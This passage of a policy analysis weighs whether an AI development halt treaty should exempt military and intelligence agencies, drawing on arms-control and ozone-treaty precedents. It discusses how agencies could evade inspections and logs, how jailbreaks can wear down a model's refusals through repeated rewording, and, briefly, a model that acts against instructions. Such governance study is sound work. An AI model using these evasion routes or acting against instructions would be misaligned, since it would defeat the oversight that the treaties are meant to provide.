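| No exemption | 80% | 5% |
| Military use exempt | 24% | 8% |

Under the exemption, the rival's suspicion stays low after a sighting even when the state is cheating, so the lower figure is not a sign of greater trust. The rival would need about eleven independent sightings to reach 80 percent suspicion, and repeated pictures of the same busy building are hardly independent.

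The exemption also hurts an honest state by giving it fewer chances to reassure its rival. Without the exemption, the state's data center would be quiet 95 percent of the time, and each quiet observation would lower the rival's suspicion from 20 to 5 percent. With the exemption, the center is quiet only 30 percent of the time.

The rival may also be more suspicious from the start, because it knows that cheating is now harder to detect and therefore more tempting. If it initially puts the chance of cheating at 35 percent, a sighting raises that to 41 percent, which is enough to worry a defense ministry but far too little to persuade other governments to impose penalties. The problem is worse the more closely the permitted activity resembles the forbidden one, and these figures assume a close resemblance.

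### Suspicion: protective work on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has had a similar problem since it took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents except in types and quantities justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." Some exception was unavoidable, since testing an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax, but the convention provides no inspectors to check what a laboratory is doing with it.

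The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian research organization that concealed military work. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have exposed the program. The United States blamed a leak from a secret weapons plant, while the Soviet government attributed the 64 deaths to contaminated meat. Smithson notes that few other countries challenged the Soviet account. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

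Secrecy and the lack of inspectors would have protected the Soviet biological weapons program even under a stricter treaty, so the exception for protective work was not the main reason the Soviet Union got away with it. But the exception did make it easier for each side to doubt the other. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. The Americans had kept a defensive program, which Soviet officials could not reliably tell from an offensive one.

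In the 1990s the members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The chairman's 2001 draft provided for visits to declared sites, visits to clear up ambiguities, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said the inspections would not catch determined cheats but would endanger business secrets and the country's biodefense work. Daley lists biodefense as one of several disputes that defeated the protocol, along with commercial confidentiality and export controls.

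About six weeks later, The New York Times revealed some of that biodefense work. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to understand the threat. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The government maintained that the work was defensive and legal. It may well have been, but American intelligence would surely have been alarmed to find the same projects in Iran.

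The convention has kept more than 180 members but still has no standing inspection system. The exception did little visible harm to membership. It did more harm by giving the most powerful member secret, arguably lawful work to protect, and so a reason to oppose inspections it might otherwise have accepted. An agency that spent years using a halted AI model under an exemption would have the same reason to oppose inspections. If negotiators granted the exemption first and left verification for later, the agency would probably resist verification.

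### Displacement: nuclear tests move underground

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections. It asked for seven a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

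Testing moved underground, where the treaty still allowed it. The United States exploded about 700 more devices after signing, more than in all the years before, and the Soviet Union exploded several hundred. The US tests were partly the result of a domestic bargain. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support for the treaty conditional on a vigorous underground program, and President Kennedy committed the government to one in a promise to the Senate.

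The gap also proved hard to close. Opponents of a complete ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique worked, but Daley notes that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and that opponents chose the ones most favorable to a cheat. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods to detect tests. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

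The 1963 treaty was still worth having because radioactive fallout declined sharply, even though France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. But fallout was what had alarmed the public, so once it declined, governments faced less pressure to stop testing altogether, and the treaty didn't slow the arms race much.

How much AI work would move to military and intelligence agencies under a halt depends on what the exemption allows. If agencies may only run the halted model, they will probably run it more, perhaps for other parts of government that have lost access. If they may also retrain it, they become the only place where frontier development is legal, and engineers, chips and money will tend to move there. AI companies already have military agreements through which work could move. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on May 1, 2026,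 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy advanced AI on its classified networks. A company barred from training its next commercial model would have a strong reason to seek a military contract to train it instead.

Like the fallout treaty, such a halt might still achieve something, because it would keep the most dangerous models off the open market. It might also calm the public while development continued out of sight.

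### Refusal: landmines in Korea

In September 1997, governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. The United States was willing to sign, but its conditions included an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American and South Korean commanders counted on mines to slow a North Korean advance toward Seoul. It also wanted to keep, for use anywhere, the self-destructing antipersonnel mines that it packaged with its antitank mines. Campaigners and most of the negotiating governments wanted a ban without exceptions or reservations, and they rejected these conditions. On September 17, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day.

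The refusal kept the treaty to one simple rule, which made any use of the weapon easy to condemn, and more than 160 states eventually joined. An exception for Korea would have been hard to confine to Korea, since Finland, Pakistan and many others could also have pointed to a dangerous border.

After the negotiators rejected an exception for Korea, the United States stayed out, so the treaty put no limits on American use of mines, even outside Korea. In 2014 President Barack Obama limited American use to Korea, which roughly matched the rejected exception. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. A treaty obligation with a Korean exception would probably have been harder to reverse than these policies. It is less likely that the exception would have attracted other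 holdouts, because China, Russia, India and both Koreas stayed out for their own reasons.

A treaty without exceptions can also lose members when circumstances change. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines on their borders. The Mine Ban Treaty offered them no exception, so they withdrew from it.

Such losses would damage an AI halt much more. The landmine treaty is useful without the United States, because a minefield that Mozambique clears stays cleared whatever the Americans do. A halt without the United States or China would not cover many of the companies it was meant to stop, so if either government insisted on an exemption, negotiators would have a stronger case for conceding one than the landmine negotiators had in Oslo.

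### How China sees American military access

China's reaction to an American exemption would matter most, but its official statements are general. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology, warning that doing so could lead to miscalculation and damage mutual trust. China could easily describe an exemption that let the Pentagon run a model denied to everyone else as an attempt to gain such an advantage, although the complaint would be weaker if the Chinese military had a matching exemption.

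Researchers at a center for AI governance at Fudan University, in Shanghai, published three analyses in June 2026 that bear on the question. One of them, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), cites unconfirmed press reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA with offensive cyber operations, and concludes that such work makes the company's call for a coordinated slowdown less persuasive. The researchers also observe that Anthropic's two remaining limits on military use, which include a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans, mainly protect Americans.

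This is the closest thing to direct evidence that privileged military access reduces foreign trust in a halt, but it is weak. The researchers had several other reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its preparations for a stock market listing, and they think major powers are unwilling to restrain themselves anyway. They might have been just as skeptical if the NSA had never used the model.

Secrecy is a second concern. *Drawing the Line* argues that outside researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress cannot get full technical details of how the Pentagon uses AI on its classified networks. Its analysis is mostly about accountability for mistakes such as the strike on the school in Minab. But if some members of Congress cannot find out what a model is doing, a foreign government is even less likely to find out, as in the Bayes example.

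The third analysis, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), examines Memorandum 11. As in Jervis's dilemma, it predicts that faster military adoption in one country will push others to catch up, especially since governments know little about how their rivals deploy AI and lack reliable channels for reporting incidents. However, this forecast is about a race without a halt. Under a halt, China could respond to an American exemption simply by using its own exemption.

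Fudan is a state university, but its researchers do not speak for the government. They also have an interest in finding fault with American policy. Chinese military AI is at least as hard for outsiders to examine as American military AI, so American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese exemption.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with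 AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Neither government has announced a limit on training, a trigger for a halt, or a rule on what its agencies could do with a halted model. Even a firm promise of human control would not settle what the agencies could do, because an intelligence officer could direct a halted model to break into a foreign power grid and still be in control of it.

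The incident channel is the most useful result for a future halt because it gives a worried government someone to ask. If Beijing saw unusual activity at an American military data center, it could raise the matter before drawing conclusions. Under an exemption, though, Washington would probably reply that the activity was permitted military use, whether or not that was true.

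## Could a narrower exemption avoid these problems?

A narrower exemption could stop an agency from keeping a halted model indefinitely or improving it, and could make some breaches easier to catch. It would not solve the problem of defensive hacking, because an agency that finds a flaw in order to repair it also learns how to exploit it.

Drafters have four main options. They could allow no exemption, so that any use of the model is a breach. They could exclude national security altogether, as the EU did. They could permit a short list of defensive uses. Or they could keep the model switched off and let the main parties, presumably the United States and China, jointly approve its use in an emergency. The conditions on a defensive list or an emergency waiver determine how narrow it is, and much depends on who decides when the permission ends. Members of the ozone treaty have tried several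 ways of making that decision.

### How the ozone treaty ends its exemptions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992 its members adopted a test for exemptions, *Decision IV/25*, published by the treaty's UN office, the Ozone Secretariat. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible substitute exists. Even then, a member may produce more of the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and existing stocks are insufficient. For most chemicals, the member must apply at least nine months before the members meet. An expert panel reviews the application and considers which earlier exemptions no longer qualify.

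Russia's aerospace industry used this procedure to keep buying CFC-113, a solvent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/4* allowed it 95 tonnes for 2013 and noted Russia's plan to stop by 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/3* set the 2015 limit at 75 tonnes. A strategic industry in a major power thus accepted temporary limits and a final date. However, Russia had filed its application for 2007 several weeks late, and the members complained in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/8* that their experts had not had time to review it in detail.

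The best evidence that expiry matters comes from methyl bromide, a pesticide used on soil and cargo. According to the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, the United States phased it out in 2005 but kept exemptions for critical uses and for quarantine and preshipment treatment. Governments have to keep applying for the critical-use exemption. The test is generous, because under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* the applicant itself determines whether losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption. Even so, critical use has almost disappeared. For 2022, the Ozone Secretariat lists approvals of 9.6 tonnes for Argentina and about 5 tonnes for Canada.

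The quarantine exemption has no end date. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) reported that quarantine use stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, while critical use fell below 40 tonnes. Part of the difference is reasonable because methyl bromide is the only treatment specified for some quarantine cases. But the treaty's experts think available alternatives could replace 30 to 40 percent of the total.

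An AI agreement could borrow both the expiry date and the test for substitutes. The obvious substitute for a halted model is an older, unrestricted one. An agency that wanted to use the halted model to summarize intercepted messages would have to show that the older model couldn't do it well enough, and the agency would probably fail.

A deadline is harder to enforce when no substitute appears. C2ES (2016), an American climate policy center, describes a case where several countries used much of their methyl bromide for one purpose that had no alternative. The members postponed the question of whether this was a breach until two years after their experts had found a substitute. An intelligence agency would ask for the same postponement. A chemical also runs out eventually, but the agency would keep what it had learned, and perhaps a copy of the weights, after its permission expired.

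### What each condition prevents

Seven conditions could narrow an exemption for a halted model. None is sufficient alone.

| Condition | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen on the day of the halt | The developer supplying a stronger version | Better tools and longer running times |
| No post-training | Adapting the model for attacks or removing its refusals | Classified files in prompts; a secret copy trained elsewhere |
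| A cap on chips | Use on a huge scale; quick retraining at the declared site | Careful work on a few valuable targets |
| Logs open to a trusted third party | Hiding jobs or withholding flaws at the declared site | What the agency does with the answers |
| Equal rights for all members | A legally privileged group of states | Unequal ability to use the rights |
| An expiry date | An exemption that survives because nobody reviews it | Knowledge and hidden copies |
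| Automatic loss after a breach | A state vetoing its own penalty | Breaches that nobody detects |

Freezing the weights and banning post-training are separate conditions because a developer could train a new version and deliver it to an agency that had done no training itself. Inspectors could check the approved file by computing its hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. They would still have to confirm that the chips were running that file.

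A cap on chips slows retraining more than it limits use. Suppose the cap is 64 H100s. Using the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, those chips would take about 18 days to reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.2 days for 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have more time to notice. When the chips run the model instead, they might operate at a tenth of their peak speed and perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token, so they could produce

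1.1 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5.5 × 10⁸ tokens a day,

or roughly 400 million words. If a thorough search of one program took 50 million tokens, the agency could search 11 programs a day. That is enough to find flaws in many important systems, whatever the agency then does with them.

Automatic loss of the permission matters because, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block the Executive Council's decisions, apparently including penalties against themselves. Article XI lets the council respond to violations by adding monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Under an automatic rule, a breach would end the permission, and the council would need consensus to restore it.

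The trigger should be something an instrument or inspector can record, such as a gap in the log. If it depended on the agency's intentions, the council would again have to settle the dispute. But an agency that could lose its exemption over a clerical error would be tempted to hide the error, and a rival might try to cause a gap by sabotage. A brief suspension for a first, minor breach would reduce both risks.

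### Can an agency find flaws without exploiting them?

Network defense is the strongest case for an exemption but also the hardest to contain, because good defensive work normally produces weapons as a by-product. A large program may have hundreds of flaws, most of them harmless. To find out which ones matter, a defender often builds a working attack, which also helps persuade the software's maker to act.

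Astra's test results show how little separates the two tasks. In OpenAI's expert tests, it found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and combined them into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Even after a repair for a flaw comes out, attackers can use that ability against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

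One way to restrict an agency is to rely on the model to refuse offensive work. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and it refused 91.5 percent of the prohibited requests. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But an agency with its own copy can keep rewording a request. If each new version had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

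1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent, but professional hackers would presumably do better than chance. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders, as OpenAI acknowledged about Astra's safeguards.

Controlling who sees the answers would probably work better. A civilian agency responsible for repairs could run the model and send each flaw to the software's maker as soon as the agency's analysts see it, so the government's hackers would have no official head start. To make withholding flaws riskier, a third party could rerun a sample of the searches and compare the results with the agency's reports.

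The log would be dangerous because it would list unrepaired flaws in software all over the world. The agency could keep the log on site and give the third party only a hash of each entry on the day the entry was made. Once a repair was available, the agency would show the third party the entry, and the third party could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This would protect the log from theft at the third party's offices, but not from spies inside the agency.

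None of this limits the agency strictly to defense. Its analysts will remember what they saw, and some may later work for the intelligence service. But fast reporting and repair can shorten the time during which their knowledge is useful for an attack.

Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack critical systems but has not yet helped defenders secure them all. They offer this as a reason not to rely on defense, but it also suggests that a defensive exemption could end once repeated searches of the most important software stop finding serious flaws.

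### Would a right to withdraw be enough?

If a state can leave the halt in an emergency, it may not need a standing exemption. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave sooner only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

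The four-month notice period is based on construction times. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train again at about the time the outsider was ready. The notice period is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

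Withdrawal suits a slow threat like this one, which the member would counter by training a new model. But four months is far too long to wait when a hospital network is already under attack. Withdrawal would also free the member from every limit just so it could perform one task, and other members would probably prepare to withdraw too.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much less attractive. It requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Leaving would therefore reduce the state's AI capability, so withdrawal could not substitute for an exemption. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because states have disputed withdrawals from other treaties. Omitting it might make the halt more durable, but it would also give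 agencies a stronger argument for an exemption, since their state would have no lawful way to leave in a crisis.

A right to withdraw could therefore replace a standing exemption for slow threats. For fast ones, an emergency waiver might be enough if it didn't depend entirely on joint approval, because one of the approving governments might be responsible for the attack.

The Montreal Protocol has a useful model. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a member need only notify the Secretariat before using up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency. Experts and the other members review the use afterwards. The MIRI draft uses a similar sequence for urgent changes to its technical limits. The Director-General can make these changes immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

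A waiver could let the repair agency run a halted model for 72 hours after giving notice and require joint approval for any longer use. An attacker with a veto could block the extension but not the first three days. However, reviewers couldn't take back what the agency had learned in that time. The agency might also declare one emergency after another, so the members could limit each state to, say, two notices a year.

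### A sample clause, and how an agency could stretch it

The following clause illustrates a defensive list with all seven conditions. The numbers are examples.

1. A member may run the halted model only to find and repair flaws in software that its public services or essential industries use.
2. It must run the weights exactly as they stood on the day of the halt, at one declared site with no more than 64 H100 chips or their equivalent. It may not train them further or train another model on their output.
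3. It must log every job and let the inspectorate rerun any job in the log.
4. It must report each flaw to the software's maker within seven days and may not use the flaw for anything else.
5. All members have these rights. A member without a copy of the model may have its software searched at another member's site.
6. This permission ends after 12 months. The members may renew it only by a new vote, and only if no unrestricted model can do the work.
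7. If the log has a gap, the weights do not match or the site turns an inspector away, the permission stops at once. It resumes only when the main parties agree.

The first paragraph barely limits the targets, and better wording wouldn't help much, because a country's public services use many of the same products as foreign governments and armies.

The agency could use the seven days in paragraph 4 to break into a network and install a backdoor that survives the repair. It could also send the maker a report too vague to act on, or tell a sister agency roughly where to look and let that agency find the flaw with an older model. Drafters could require an immediate report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, but a hint passed between colleagues would still be almost impossible to prove.

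Paragraph 2 freezes the weights but not the software around them. The agency could make the model more capable without further training by giving it better tools, a searchable record of its past successes and several copies of itself to check its work. Engineers could also ask it to design training methods for a successor, since the clause forbids training another model on its output but not acting on its advice.

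Paragraph 5 is meant to make the exemption fairer, but the government that runs the site could learn about flaws in its neighbors' software before they did. Small states might therefore reasonably prefer not to make requests under it.

Under paragraph 6, the agency would probably run the comparison with older models itself, and it would have no reason to try hard to get good results from them. An independent body should run it instead. Even then, the members would argue about definitions. The Ozone Secretariat still reports confusion over which uses of methyl bromide count as quarantine and preshipment treatment, even though an inspector can weigh the chemical.

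### Comparing the four designs

The designs differ most in what inspectors can conclude when they find the model running. Without an exemption, any use is a breach. With emergency waivers, any use without a notice is a breach, and the model should be off most of the time. With a defensive list, inspectors must judge whether each job qualifies, and the limits of monitoring apply to those judgments. Under a full exclusion, inspectors have no authority to judge any use.

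Emergency waivers look like the best compromise if officials halted the model because outsiders could use it for hacking. They would not allow the sustained search for flaws that a defensive list would, but an international team could do some of that work. A ban without exemptions is the safer choice if the model itself acts against instructions, because every other design lets somebody run it.

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score is good in every column except remaining danger. The scores assume a halt prompted by the risk of misuse, a defensive list with all seven conditions, and waivers that begin with 72 hours on notice. The last column is the most speculative, because no government has publicly stated which design it would accept.

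| Design | Security value | Remaining danger | Ease of checking | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 1: agencies lose the model even for repairs | 1: mainly hidden copies | 4: any use is a breach | 2: major powers may refuse to join |
| Full national security exclusion | 4: agencies may use it for anything, but so may their rivals | 5: attacks and retraining are both allowed | 1: inspectors have no authority | 3: attractive to agencies, resented by states without a model |
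| Short list of defensive uses | 3: steady repair work, with some delays | 3: each flaw found can also serve an attack | 2: inspectors must judge each job | 3: easy to defend in public, but intrusive |
| Jointly approved emergency waivers | 2: help in a crisis, little in between | 2: short periods of use, with possible false emergencies | 3: any use without notice is a breach | 3: equal terms, but agencies will dislike the veto |
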